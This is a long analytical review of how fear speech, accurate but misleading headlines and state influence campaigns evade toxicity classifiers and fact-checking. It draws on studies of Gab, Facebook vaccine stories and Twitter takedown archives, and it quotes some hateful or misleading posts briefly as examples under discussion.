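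Hate speech on Gab was mostly insults, while fear speech tended to make an argument. In one typical fear post, a user says that hundreds of South Americans are marching through Mexico towards the American border and nobody is stopping them, calls this a threat to national security and asks what the army is for. Popular fear posts often described particular incidents or cited statistics, some of them false, such as the claim that 80,000 white people had died in a genocide in South Africa.

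Fear speech isn't always civil, though. One post that annotators labelled as fear speech complains of "Jewish poison" in the media, and another popular one contains a racial slur.

An earlier study by some of the same researchers suggests why people might choose the milder form. Saha, Mathew and colleagues (2021), in *Short is the Road that Leads from Fear to Hate*, collected 2.7 million messages from public WhatsApp groups about Indian politics. India has strict laws against hate speech, so people who want to turn readers against Muslims have a reason to be indirect. The researchers told annotators to look for fear built on past or present events, which can be real, or on misread scripture or speculation about future domination.

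### The labels and the classifier

Four trained students and 103 crowd workers labelled about 10,000 Gab posts, which the researchers had selected using keywords likely to find hostile material. They marked about 1,800 posts as fear speech and 4,000 as hate speech. Agreement was low, with a kappa of 0.34, close to the 0.36 in the WhatsApp study. The students agreed more often on an initial set of 1,000 posts, where Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure, was 0.51, compared with 0.30 for the full project. Training probably helped, but the definition depends on what a post is meant to do, and annotators had to guess that from the words.

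The researchers then built a classifier from BERT, a language model from 2018. They first trained it further on Gab posts to learn how people wrote there. They then trained it on the human labels, together with an estimate of the emotions in each post. It reached a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores across the labels) of 0.63. The emotion estimate contributed only 0.01 of that.

Saha and colleagues used this model to label the whole archive, counting a post as fear speech only if the model's confidence exceeded 0.7. This yielded about 400,000 fear posts and, with a stricter cut-off, 700,000 hate posts. Experts checked a small sample of the fear speech labels and found that a little over 70 percent were right. If that rate holds across the archive, roughly 120,000 of the fear posts are mislabelled. In the WhatsApp study, the best model had a precision of 0.51 on fear speech, and the researchers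 did not analyse the posts it flagged further.

### Toxicity scores

Saha and colleagues also ran the hand-labelled Gab posts through Perspective. Hate speech had an average toxicity score of 0.69, fear speech 0.51 and all other posts 0.47. In the WhatsApp study, fear speech averaged 0.48, while hate speech against Muslims from a separate dataset averaged 0.57.

The Gab paper's abstract says that fear speech has "almost zero toxic content", which seems inconsistent with an average toxicity score of 0.51. Fear speech scored barely higher than ordinary posts. Those posts also scored high, probably because the keywords favoured heated subjects and many people on Gab were rude. A threshold low enough to catch most of the fear speech would therefore catch many ordinary posts too. On a politer platform, both averages might be lower, but it could be just as hard to separate the two with a toxicity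 filter.

### How far fear speech travelled

The study compared the 479 users who posted the most fear speech with the 483 who posted the most hate speech, leaving out anyone who belonged to both groups. The fear-speech users had more followers and held more central positions in the network, so they more often linked people who had no direct connection. They also reached the network's innermost core sooner, on average 2.8 months after joining, compared with 3.3 months for the hate-speech users.

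Fear-speech users had slightly more contact with what the paper calls normal users, people whose posts the model never labelled as fear or hate speech. Normal users made up 21 percent of fear-speech users' followers and 18 percent of hate-speech users' followers. The researchers examined 179 active normal users who followed at least one person from each group. Fear speech made up about 1.5 percent of the posts these users received and hate speech about 2 percent, yet they reposted an average of 1.10 fear posts and only 0.28 hate posts. This fourfold difference comes from only about 250 reposts in all.

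These findings don't establish that fear speech attracted followers. Only 4 percent of the fear-speech users' posts were fear speech, so the other 96 percent may explain their following. The reposting result is better evidence because it concerns the posts themselves.

Saha and colleagues also showed crowd workers 100 pairs of posts, each with one fear speech post and one hate speech post, and asked which they believed more. The majority chose the fear speech post in 69 pairs. This is a weak test, since many hate speech posts are plain insults with no claim to believe. A comparison with ordinary news posts would have shown more about how convincing fear speech is.

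The researchers also applied their Gab model to 4.1 million tweets from 2016 to 2022, which they collected by searching for keywords from the fear-speech topics on Gab. The model labelled about 400,000 tweets as fear speech and 31,000 as hate speech. The researchers attribute this difference to Twitter's moderation of hate speech, which may well have contributed, but the keyword search was also bound to favour fear speech.

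### Why a true crime report gives a toxicity classifier nothing to detect

One of the most popular fear posts on Gab was about a shooting in September 2017: "She was killed by a Sudanese migrant in church yesterday in Antioch, Tennessee." The post added that the victim's family had lost a mother and complained that the media were silent. It received 625 likes and 268 reposts. The killing was real, and apart from the complaint, a local newspaper could have printed much the same words.

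Suppose a city has 1,000 assaults a year, and members of one minority commit 100 of them. The minority makes up a tenth of the population, so its members commit assaults at the same rate as everyone else. Someone starts an account that posts a short, accurate report of each of those 100 assaults and never mentions the other 900.

Each report, like the civil comment about Mill Road, would get a low toxicity score, say 0.10. The classifier scores every post separately, so the hundredth report would also get 0.10, and the account's average and maximum would both be 0.10.

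Now suppose the local newspaper reports 100 of the city's assaults, chosen at random, in the same style. About ten involve the minority. The newspaper's average score is also 0.10. Someone who reads only the account could easily conclude that the minority commits nearly all the city's assaults, while the newspaper's readers would get the proportion about right. The difference comes from the 900 assaults that the account leaves out, which don't appear in any post.

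The account does have to name the minority, and some identity terms raise Perspective's scores. But those terms would also raise the score of a newspaper report in which a member of the minority was the victim, so the increase doesn't help find the account.

Selection is visible only across many posts. Sobhy (2026) examined 902,111 headlines from 25 French news outlets in *Framing by Wording, Framing by Selection*, measuring each outlet's choice of stories separately from its wording. Crime, conflict, scandal and similar subjects accounted for 31 percent of all headlines, but 82 percent of those from Fdesouche, a far-right news aggregator. A program that scored the tone of each headline separately would not measure that concentration.

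However, perfectly neutral crime feeds may be rarer in practice than the argument suggests. Fdesouche also used loaded words, blame, threats or rhetorical questions in 73 percent of its headlines, about twice the overall rate. Three other outlets stood out for their choice of stories but not for their mix of these devices, yet about half of their headlines used at least one. Sobhy's method compares outlets only with one another, so to find out whether an outlet covers crime by one group more than the facts warrant, a researcher would also need records of the crimes it ignored.

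### When a warning looks the same

A classifier that did flag reports like the one from Antioch would also flag useful warnings. For example, someone might post: "Members of the Northside militia fired at a mosque last night. They are armed and have named two more. Please stay at home." This post reports a real event, presents a group as an imminent danger and urges readers to act, but it also gives the neighbours information they need.

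Whether the militia post counts as fear speech depends on the definition. The Gab study's definition excludes it because a militia is not a religious or ethnic group. Greipl, Hohner and colleagues (2024) use a broader definition in *"You are doomed!" Crisis-specific and Dynamic Use of Fear Speech*. It covers any deliberate portrayal of a group or institution as "inherently and/or imminently harmful", which seems to include the post. They needed this breadth because they studied German far-right, conspiracy and anti-lockdown channels on Telegram, which often direct fear at governments and elites.

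Greipl and colleagues admit that an outsider can't easily tell sincere fear from bigotry disguised as fear. Their coding scheme therefore relies on "affective flags", which are emotionally charged words such as "disaster" and "terror", or expressions that divide people into "us" and "them". A post that describes a threat with few or no flags goes into a separate category for reasoned concern and objective reporting. Fear speech can be just as long and well argued, but it contains the flags.

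This rule has the advantage of not flagging calm reporting. But it also misses the selective crime account, whose reports are all calm, and it may flag the mosque's neighbours if they are frightened enough to write "terror". A propagandist can avoid flagged language more easily than a person in danger can.

Greipl and colleagues also suggest that an explicit call to action, such as "Lock them up!", could be a sign that someone is using fear strategically. But good warnings have calls to action too. *From Emotion to Expression* (Shankaran, Lapesa and Wagner, 2026) reviews research on public health campaigns, which finds that frightening messages work best when they also tell people what to do about the danger. An anti-smoking advertisement might do this by giving a helpline number. The content of the instruction matters more than its presence, because ringing a helpline harms no one, while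 "Lock them up!" calls for harming other people.

Shankaran and colleagues define fear speech as deliberate communication that portrays something as a threat, with the main aim of arousing fear or concern in order to influence people. They note that it need not be hostile, citing anti-smoking campaigns. A perfect fear-speech detector would therefore flag a good deal of useful public information, and someone would still have to decide which fears were justified. Applying the definition also requires judging intent, which is difficult from the text alone.

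Moderators can better distinguish warnings from fear-mongering by checking whether the event happened, whether the post blames a whole group for what one person did, and whether its author ever reports the same crime when someone outside that group commits it. The last check is probably the most revealing, but it requires access to the author's other posts.

The Gab model's errors show how poor a guide to fear speech wording alone can be. One tweet that the paper presents as fear speech is about Jews controlling the media in the silences between the beats of "Santa Claus Is Comin' to Town", and it reads like a joke. One of the paper's Facebook examples says that attention goes mostly to illegal migrants who cross by land, while data show more of them trying to come by water. Apart from the phrase "illegal aliens", the post could be the opening of a routine news story, but it could also be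 part of a long campaign to make readers afraid of migrants.

### Detection since 2023

Shankaran and colleagues found only three works that study fear speech explicitly: the WhatsApp, Gab and Telegram studies described above. They also found 37 datasets that could be of some use, most of them made for related problems such as propaganda, where annotators may tag an "appeal to fear". Only 13 of the 37 came with annotation guidelines.

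The Telegram researchers reported that their coders agreed on 88 percent of 100 test posts when they only had to say whether each was fear speech. That figure doesn't allow for chance agreement, so it isn't directly comparable with the much lower figure for Gab. In a later sample, about 13 percent of posts were fear speech. If the test posts had the same share, 88 percent agreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.47.

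Their classifier labelled between 21 and 34 percent of the posts from these channels as fear speech. The human coders found much less in their sample, which the researchers had balanced across topics, channel types and time. The two sets of posts differ, but false alarms may account for part of the gap, especially since half of the classifier's training data was fear speech.

Gerard, Hanley and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Narrative Divide*, trained a newer model on the Gab study's labels and applied it to posts on X and Truth Social from the 2024 American presidential campaign. Its macro-F1 was about the same as the original model's, roughly 0.62. They counted only posts that scored above 0.75, and found more fear speech in narratives that began on Truth Social than in those that began on X. At a stricter cut-off of 0.9, the difference was 23.5 percent. This kind of comparison can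 still be valid despite many mistakes if the model makes them equally often on both platforms, but that many mistakes would make the model unreliable for deciding whether to remove a particular post.

Sobhy's headline study used recent language models for a related task. Three open models labelled 10,000 headlines, partly for whether the wording cast someone or something as a danger. A classifier trained on the majority labels reached an F1 of 0.75 for this threat framing, which is higher than 0.62, but many of the models' threat labels were false positives. Two people labelled 499 of the headlines without seeing the models' answers. Measured against their labels, the models' labels for threat framing had a recall of 0.86 and a precision of only 0.42, so a classifier that copied the models perfectly would be wrong in more than half of its flags on that sample.

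## Accurate but misleading vaccine headlines on Facebook

In *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (Science, May 2024), Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand compared news stories about COVID-19 vaccines that fact-checkers had flagged with unflagged stories, many from mainstream outlets, that made the vaccines look harmful. They estimated that the unflagged stories did 46 times as much to reduce Americans' intention to get vaccinated.

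### The two experiments

VaccineNation describes the first experiment, in which 8,603 Americans rated their willingness to get a COVID-19 vaccine before and after seeing one post. The post was either neutral or one of 40 pieces of vaccine misinformation that fact-checkers had debunked. Seeing one piece of misinformation lowered willingness by 1.5 percentage points on average. The effect varied a good deal between items, and an item could be false without having an effect.

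The second experiment repeated the procedure with 10,122 Americans and 90 vaccine articles widely shared on Facebook. Another group rated the headlines for how surprising, plausible and familiar they were, which party they favoured, and whether they suggested that the vaccine was harmful or helpful. Only this last rating consistently predicted a headline's effect. False headlines tended to do more damage, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for suggested harm. Whether a headline came from a mainstream site or a low-quality one also made no significant difference.

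In the first study of *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions*, a single exposure to misinformation did not significantly change people's intentions. This may be compatible with an effect of 1.5 points, which is easy to miss without thousands of participants.

### Views multiplied by effect

Allen and her co-authors treat a story's impact as the number of times people saw it multiplied by the effect of seeing it once. For a group of stories, they add up these products. Dividing the sum by the number of Facebook users gives the average impact per user:

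*impact per user = sum of (views × effect per view) ÷ users*

The view counts came from Facebook and covered 13,206 links about the vaccines from the first three months of 2021, each shared publicly more than 100 times. The researchers could not test that many headlines on people, so they predicted the effect of each one using the 130 items from the experiments, further human ratings and a language-processing model.

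The links received 2.7 billion views. Those that fact-checkers had rated as false, out of context or a mixture received 8.7 million, or 0.3 percent. If each of these views lowered the viewer's intention to get vaccinated by 1.5 points, the total drop would be about 13 million points, or 0.056 points for each of Facebook's 233 million American users. The published figure is 0.05, presumably lower because the researchers predicted each link's effect separately.

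*How should we address stories of death after vaccination?*, an article by the physician Kristen Panthagani in the newsletter Your Local Epidemiologist, gives the published figure for the unflagged sceptical stories as 2.3 points per user. Across 233 million users, that totals 536 million points. Iyer (2024), in *Reviewing New Science on Social Media, Misinformation, and Partisan Assortment*, reports that these stories were less persuasive per view than the flagged ones. If each view accounted for 1 point, an assumption for illustration, the unflagged stories would have needed 536 million views.

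| | Flagged misinformation | Unflagged sceptical stories |
|---|---|---|
| **Views** | 8.7 million | 536 million (implied) |
| **Effect per view** | 1.5 points | 1 point (assumed) |
| **Views × effect** | 13 million points | 536 million points |
| **Impact per user** | 0.056 points | 2.3 points |

In this example, an unflagged story has only two-thirds of the effect of a flagged one, but people see unflagged stories about 62 times as often. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) reports that one story received 54.9 million views. That story would have matched the impact of all flagged misinformation combined if each view had lowered vaccination intentions by just 0.24 points.

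### What the calculation assumes

The experiments measured people's stated intentions immediately after they saw a headline, which some may have forgotten by the next day. The researchers estimate that about 3 million more Americans would have been vaccinated without the sceptical stories. This is lower than 2.3 percent of 233 million, which is 5.4 million, so they presumably allowed for people who don't act on their intentions, but the conversion is still rough.

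The calculation also doesn't correct for who saw which stories. If sceptical stories mostly reached people who had already decided against the vaccine, they changed fewer decisions than the total implies. The effect in the first experiment did not vary significantly with people's initial intentions, which is somewhat reassuring. But those participants were shown a headline directly, while Facebook users can scroll past one without taking it in. Adding up views also assumes that the effect doesn't shrink with repetition. The average user saw about twelve vaccine links in three months, and the twelfth probably had less effect than the first.

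The predictions are another source of error, since the researchers had tested only about one headline for every hundred links. Random errors would largely cancel out, but consistently overestimating the effect of the most popular stories would inflate the total, because those stories account for most of it.

Iyer notes that the total includes only links that the model predicted would increase hesitancy. Encouraging stories may have pushed intentions the other way, so the total does not measure the net effect of vaccine news on Facebook.

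These problems cast more doubt on the estimate of 3 million than on the comparison. If every effect were half as large, the unflagged stories would still have 46 times the impact of the flagged ones. The ranking would reverse only if the researchers had overestimated the impact of the unflagged stories by a factor of more than 46 relative to the flagged ones, which is hard to believe.

Flagged links may have had so few views partly because Facebook showed them to fewer people, so the low count doesn't mean fact-checking was pointless. Not every unflagged story is accurate, because fact-checkers never look at most links. Sites with low credibility ratings received 5.1 percent of the views, about sixteen times as many as the flagged links. The data also left out photos, videos and text posts, so VaccineNation calls the total a lower bound. But if false claims circulate more in those formats,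 including them would also narrow the gap.

### The most-viewed headline

The story with 54.9 million views was about Gregory Michael, a 56-year-old Miami doctor who died in January 2021 of a rare blood disorder. The South Florida Sun Sentinel wrote it and the Chicago Tribune republished it under the headline "A 'healthy' doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID-19 vaccine", followed by the news that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was investigating why. Michigan Public's *Facebook's Most Viewed Article In Early 2021 Raised Doubt About COVID Vaccine* (2021) calls the article factual and notes that it mentioned nobody had found a link to the vaccine, but the headline left this out.

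A toxicity classifier would almost certainly give the headline a low score, because its tone is that of ordinary news.

The headline is harder to fact-check because the facts it states are true. Dr. Gregory Michael died about two weeks after he was vaccinated, and the CDC was investigating. The implied claim that the vaccine killed him is doubtful. Snopes' *Did COVID-19 Vaccination Cause Dr. Gregory Michael's Death?* (2021) rated that claim "Unproven". One blood specialist was certain that the vaccine was related to the death, while a vaccine expert said that people were only guessing. Logically Facts, another fact-checking site, rated a similar claim misleading while the investigation was still open.

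In April, the medical examiner's office classified the death as natural and said there was no medical certainty that the shot had caused the disorder. ClickOrlando's headline, *Florida doctor died of natural cause, not from vaccine* (2021), overstates the finding in the other direction, since a lack of certainty that the vaccine caused the death does not show that something else did.

Meta, Facebook's owner, lets fact-checkers rate cases like this as "missing context". As of 2024, Meta's *Content ratings fact-checkers use* applies this rating to content that implies a false claim without stating it. One example is using correlated data to suggest a causal effect that is "verifiably false". Nobody could verify that the vaccine had not killed Michael, so a fact-checker who followed that example strictly would not have flagged the headline.

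Most readers never reached the article's caveat. Walsh reports in *Study shows impact of misleading headlines from mainstream news* that more than 90 percent of people browsing social media read only the headline. Many would naturally conclude that the vaccine had killed a healthy man and might kill them.

The second conclusion is more misleading. Suppose a million people get a harmless vaccine, and one in a thousand people like them dies each year. About 38 will die by coincidence within two weeks of the injection, and a newspaper could write an accurate headline about each. Michael's death may not have been a coincidence, because other vaccines have caused the same disorder in extremely rare cases. But even the specialist who blamed the vaccine expected such deaths to be very rare and thought they should not discourage people from getting vaccinated. The headline therefore gives a poor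 idea of the risk, whichever expert was right about the cause.

### Detecting what a claim leaves out

Tang, Wang and Tung (2025), in *The Missing Parts*, built TRACER to detect half-truths, which they define as accurate claims that leave out facts which would make their implied message much less plausible. TRACER runs as an extra step after an ordinary automated fact-checker.

In one TRACER example, an ordinary fact-checker rated the claim "Under the Obama economy, utility bills are higher" true because bills had risen. TRACER first sorts the available evidence into what the claim mentions and what it leaves out. It then infers the intended message, in this case that Obama's policies were to blame. It lists the assumptions behind that message and checks whether the message would still hold if each one were false. Then it searches the omitted evidence for anything relevant to the assumptions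 the message depends on. Here it found that electricity prices had risen faster under the previous president, so it changed the verdict to half-true.

A test of TRACER used 2,000 claims rated by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Adding TRACER to HiSS, a system that splits a claim into parts and checks each one, raised recall on half-truths from 0.38 to 0.67 and F1 from 0.44 to just over 0.60. Precision hardly changed, at 0.55, so nearly half of the combined system's half-true verdicts were still wrong.

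Inferring the message alone raised F1 on half-truths substantially, to 0.51. Adding the assumptions raised it to 0.61, but also produced so many false alarms that average performance across true, half-true and false claims fell. Discarding unimportant assumptions more than made up for that fall.

This is progress, but the test was easier than the task a platform would face. The evidence came from PolitiFact's articles, so a journalist had already found the missing facts. Only 93 of the 2,000 claims were fully true, and F1 on those was 0.47. On a platform where most posts are accurate and reasonably complete, TRACER might wrongly flag many of them. Tang and colleagues tested it only on political claims and say it needs testing on other subjects, such as health.

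In January 2021, nobody knew whether the vaccine had caused the death reported in the Miami headline, so no search could have found the answer. A system could have found that millions of people had already been vaccinated, but to use that fact, it would have needed to infer that the headline also implied something about the vaccine's risk.

Other systems look for missing facts in related news. OmiGraph, the system in *Reasoning About the Unsaid*, compares an article with others on the same subject and labels the apparent purpose of each omission. For a story about Chicago's dispute with the Trump administration over immigration, it retrieved useful reports about the city's lawsuit, but also an article about criminal police in Mexico. Such irrelevant comparisons could lead it to treat a reasonable omission as suspicious. *Latent Causal Void* (2026) describes a system that writes out the missing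 fact instead of reducing it to a label, which should at least make mistakes easier for a person to spot.

Cherry-picking is occasionally visible in the text itself. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) gives the example of a German newspaper report on a poll about the public broadcaster ARD. The report said that only half of respondents found ARD's programmes politically balanced and 22 percent found them left-leaning. It omitted the 19 percent who found them conservative. Software could use simple arithmetic to detect that the published figures leave 28 percent of respondents unaccounted for, but most selective reporting doesn't leave such an obvious gap.

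*Integrating Causal Reasoning into Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) proposes a more general rule that compares each pair of evidence statements attached to a claim and flags possible cherry-picking if the two are inconsistent. The rule could catch someone who uses evidence inconsistently, but it could also flag an honest writer who reports conflicting studies. It would miss a cherry-picker whose chosen facts all agree.

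*RCMN* (2026) found much the same limit when it tested models on posts that combine text and images. Given only a claim and some context, the models could often predict how readers would interpret a message. They were much less reliable at identifying how the message misled, especially when it did so by omission. A model may therefore predict that readers will blame the vaccine for the doctor's death without being able to tell whether they would be right.

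### Notes that add context

A platform can leave a misleading story up and add the missing facts beside it. Meta's fact-checkers could do this with the "missing context" rating. Posts with this rating generally got a label but no cut in distribution, according to Meta's *Fact-Checked Misinformation*. Meta has since dropped its fact-checkers in the United States, as Context's *Meta drops fact checkers in US* reports.

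Allen has suggested crowdsourced systems such as Community Notes on the social network X. Volunteers write notes on posts, other volunteers rate the notes, and X displays those that earn a "helpful" status. The form reproduced in *Request a Note* (2025) lets volunteers cite missing context as a reason a post is misleading, so they can also write notes on posts that make true statements.

Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, found that notes reduced reposts and that early notes worked better than late ones. The effects were largest for altered images and videos and for satire that people might take seriously, so this evidence is less encouraging for accurate but misleading headlines. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) reviews evidence that notes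 also make replies angrier and can draw attention to the posts they correct. Notes also don't seem to reform the people who post misleading material, according to *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026).

The bigger problem is that few accurate posts get a note. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, studied 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok, X's AI assistant, to verify. Grok judged about 9,800 of them true, and 1.6 percent of those displayed a note. Of these notes, 37.4 percent dealt with framing, context, outdated information or side details without disputing the main claim. Context notes on true posts are therefore rare, with fewer than 60 on about 9,800 posts, though most of the posts probably didn't need one and Grok's verdicts are not always right.

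X's rules make notes that add context to accurate posts rarer than they need to be. A volunteer has to classify a post as either potentially misleading or not misleading, and X never displays a note if its writer chose "not misleading". Someone who wants to add "this is true, but such deaths are very rare" can therefore reach readers only by calling the post misleading. Volunteers wrote 2,981 notes confirming posts in Wack and Warren's sample, and X displayed none of them.

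A note's effect also depends on when it appears. The median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after someone first asked Grok about the post. If a note on the Miami story had appeared after half the views and halved the effect of each later view, the story's total impact would have fallen by only a quarter. That impact would still have been much greater than that of all the flagged misinformation, assuming each view caused a 1-point drop.

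### Should platforms act on accurate reporting?

Reports of deaths after vaccination are sometimes warnings that people need. Panthagani points out that the Johnson & Johnson vaccine caused rare deaths from a clotting disorder, and that other COVID-19 vaccines caused rare deaths from heart inflammation. She argues that discouraging such reports would make real dangers harder to discover, and that suppressing true stories would be the fastest way to lose the public's trust. *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025) similarly objects to using the Facebook study as a reason not to publish sceptical stories, since many criticisms of vaccines are well founded.

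The views-times-effect calculation can't resolve this objection, because it measures how much a story reduces vaccination, not how much it misleads. An accurate, carefully worded warning about a dangerous batch of vaccine would count as harmful if it reduced people's intention to get vaccinated, while a headline that exaggerated the vaccine's safety would not. A platform that demoted stories by their estimated impact would be taking a side on vaccination, even if it meant only to reduce confusion.

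The usual reply is that nobody has to remove anything. Rand wants editors to ask whether a headline is likely to mislead readers, as well as whether it is false. The Tribune could have written "Miami doctor dies after COVID-19 vaccine; no link found so far", using a fact already in its article. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024) gives another example, a widely read story from before the 2020 election about discarded military ballots, most of them for Donald Trump. The headline didn't mention that there were only nine, though including the number would have added just one word.

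It is unclear how much improving headlines would help, because the experiments compared different stories rather than two headlines for the same story. Publishers that write duller headlines may also lose readers to those that don't. Context notes avoid that problem, and Panthagani supports adding them to stories that go viral, but someone still has to judge which true stories need them. Fact-checkers respond to accusations of censorship by saying that explaining why something is untrue is itself free speech. This defence fits false claims better than accurate headlines, where the dispute is about emphasis.

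Allen suggests that platforms give priority to content from the accounts with the most followers. More simply, platforms could have people review the links with the most views, whatever their subject or tone. The Miami story accounted for 2 percent of all views of vaccine links in the study, so reviewing that one story could have covered six times as many views as all the links fact-checkers flagged.

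## Influence campaigns on Twitter: what a toxicity filter would have caught

An influence operation is a coordinated campaign to shape public opinion, often run by a state through disguised accounts. When Twitter (now X) caught such campaigns between 2018 and 2021, it removed the accounts and published everything they had posted. Researchers can use this archive to count how many posts a toxicity filter would have flagged.

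According to *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (2023), Twitter removed the accounts for breaking its rules against artificially amplifying conversations, for example with fake accounts or automation. A campaign can break those rules without posting anything rude or false.

### What Perspective flagged in 56 million posts

Shafin and Ahmed (2025), in *Toxicity in State Sponsored Information Operations*, ran Perspective on 56 million posts by 42,405 accounts that Twitter had tied to 18 states or regions. They counted a post as toxic if it scored above 0.5 on any of Perspective's six main attributes, and only 1.53 percent of the posts did. The rate ranged from 0.25 percent for Armenia to 5.28 percent for Russia. Saudi accounts, with a rate of 0.35 percent, wrote 39 percent of all the posts, which lowered the overall rate. The median across the 18 was about 2.2 percent.

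Flagging a post when any of six attributes scores above 0.5 is a generous rule. About a third of the flagged posts passed that threshold only on attributes other than toxicity, such as profanity or threat. A filter that used the toxicity score alone would have flagged 1.0 percent of the archive.

A third of the accounts posted something toxic at least once, but this figure depends heavily on how much an account posts. The Cuban accounts had a below-average rate of toxic posts, 1.28 percent, yet 82 percent of them had at least one because they had posted about 9,100 times each. The Tanzanian accounts had twice the rate of toxic posts but averaged only 19 posts each, and just 13 percent of them had a toxic one. Suspending every account with even one toxic post would mostly catch prolific users, whether or not they belonged to an influence campaign.

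Two people checked 500 English posts, half of which Perspective had flagged. One agreed with Perspective about 90 percent of the time and the other about 93 percent. These figures do not show how many of the disagreements were toxic posts that Perspective had failed to flag. Even a few misses would matter, because the archive contains 65 unflagged posts for every flagged one. If 5 of the 250 unflagged posts in the sample were toxic and the same share held throughout the archive, Perspective would have missed 1.1 million toxic posts, more than it found.

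### Why 1.53 percent is not a recall figure

This archive doesn't label which posts are state propaganda, so we can't use it to calculate a toxicity filter's recall or conclude that the filter catches 1.53 percent of propaganda. Seckin, Pote and colleagues (2024) explain in *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations* that Twitter released the accounts' entire timelines, including posts that weren't part of the campaign. A hijacked account's timeline, for instance, contains everything its original owner wrote.

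Suppose a Twitter account has 1,000 posts, 800 by a football fan and 200 by the campaign that later took it over. A toxicity filter flags 15 posts, a flag rate of 1.5 percent. Its recall on campaign posts could be anywhere from zero, if all 15 are the fan swearing at referees, to 7.5 percent, if all 15 are the campaign's. Its recall on manipulative posts could differ from its recall on campaign posts, since campaigns also post harmless material to look normal.

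The flag rate shows only that a moderator who reviewed just the flagged posts would have missed more than 98 percent of what these accounts published.

The figure also does not show that the campaigns were unusually polite, because Shafin and Ahmed did not score ordinary users for comparison. *The influence of coordinated behavior on toxicity* (2023) makes that comparison, scoring each user by the most toxic tenth of their tweets. Coordinated users wrote harsher tweets than the ones they retweeted. On average, they were less toxic than other users when retweets were counted, but more toxic when only original tweets were.

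Before scoring the posts, Shafin and Ahmed also left out those in languages Perspective does not support, including Persian and Bangla. They scored 2,824 posts from the Bangladeshi campaign, while Seckin and colleagues list 26,212. For Catalonia, the figures are 1,168 and 9,489. The gap is widest for Turkey. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Political Retweet Rings and Compromised Accounts* describes a Turkish network that had tweeted about 37 million times, and Shafin and Ahmed scored 475,261 Turkish posts, about 1.3 percent of that number. The toxicity rate for Turkey may therefore reflect very little of what the network told Turkish readers.

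### Toxic posts drew more engagement, mostly in Russia

Toxic posts drew an average of 20.63 likes, reposts and replies, while other posts drew 3.46. To find the toxic posts' share of all engagement, multiply each average by the share of posts it applies to:

*0.0153 × 20.63 ÷ (0.0153 × 20.63 + 0.9847 × 3.46) = 0.085*

Toxic posts made up 1.5 percent of the archive but drew about 8.5 percent of its engagement, so toxicity matters more than its frequency suggests. Still, a filter that removed every toxic post would have left more than nine-tenths of the engagement.

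Most of this effect comes from Russian accounts, which wrote 6 percent of the posts and received about half of all engagement. The last column below subtracts the Russian posts and their engagement from the totals.

| | All 18 | Russia | The other 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Toxic share of posts** | 1.53% | 5.28% | 1.29% |
| **Engagement per toxic post** | 20.6 | 86.1 | 3.7 |
| **Engagement per other post** | 3.5 | 27.9 | 2.0 |
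| **Toxic share of engagement** | 8.5% | 14.7% | 2.4% |

Outside Russia, toxic posts still drew nearly twice as much engagement as others, but they accounted for only 2.4 percent of the total. In Honduras, Saudi Arabia and Catalonia, toxic posts drew less engagement than others.

Shafin and Ahmed suggest that some states deliberately use toxicity to gain attention. This is plausible for Russia, but the averages don't establish it. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Dispatches from the June 2020 Twitter Inauthentic Activity Takedown* (2020) reports that many of the most popular accounts in one Russia-linked takedown belonged to a business that sold retweets. These accounts posted jokes or photographs and were typically not political. If they are in the data, a vulgar joke with thousands of likes counts as a highly engaging toxic post from a Russian influence operation. Some engagement may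 also come from a campaign's own accounts, since the Turkish network included rings of accounts that retweeted for the ruling party.

### How to find a campaign without judging its words

Suppose forty accounts post the civil Mill Road comment about twelve crashes since the cycle lane opened, all within ten minutes of each other. Perspective would give each copy the same low score. But forty strangers are very unlikely to choose the same two sentences at the same time, so the repetition is evidence that someone organised them. Behaviour-based detection looks for such coincidences. *Beyond Content* (2026), which reviews this work, describes the key signal as shared behaviour and "not necessarily message meaning".

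The same approach can find accounts that look unremarkable individually. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) describes 1,140 coordinated bots that may each appear normal but post and interact with content in very similar ways. Some state campaigns differed much less from ordinary users, partly because some campaigns employ real people.

In *Israel-Hamas War on X*, Elmas, Silva and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to 4.5 million tweets, nearly all from the first ten weeks of the war that began in October 2023. They looked for pairs of accounts that retweeted the same people, used the same words or hashtags, or shared the same links or images. For each type of behaviour, they listed how often each account used each item, giving less weight to items that many accounts used. They then compared the accounts' lists using cosine similarity.

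A simplified example without the weighting shows how this works. Account A retweets a press office 8 times and a newspaper 6 times. Account B does so 4 and 3 times. Their similarity is

*(8 × 4 + 6 × 3) ÷ (√(8² + 6²) × √(4² + 3²)) = 50 ÷ 50 = 1*

This is the maximum, even though B is half as active as A, because A and B divide their retweets in the same proportions. Account C retweets the newspaper 6 times and a football club 8 times, so its similarity to A is 36 ÷ 100, or 0.36.

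Elmas and colleagues kept only the most similar pairs of accounts, about one in 100,000, and linked them into a network. Eleven connected groups had at least six members each and together contained 541 accounts. Every remaining link came from shared retweets or shared wording. The campaigns used very simple methods, mostly mass retweeting and copied text.

### The polite group and the toxic group

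To find out which groups spread misleading claims, Elmas and colleagues took the 191 posts that at least five members of a group had retweeted. They asked GPT 5.2, a language model from OpenAI, which of these were misleading, and one researcher checked the 12 it picked. Nobody checked the other 179, so the model may have missed some misleading posts.

The 12 posts came from only three groups. The largest, which mainly retweeted accounts associated with Iran's Supreme Leader, spread six of them about the explosion at Al-Ahli hospital in Gaza. These blamed Israel outright or treated deleted Israeli posts as proof of its guilt. Independent investigations still disagree about who was responsible. An Indonesian-language group spread a false report that an abducted woman, Shani Louk, had been found alive.

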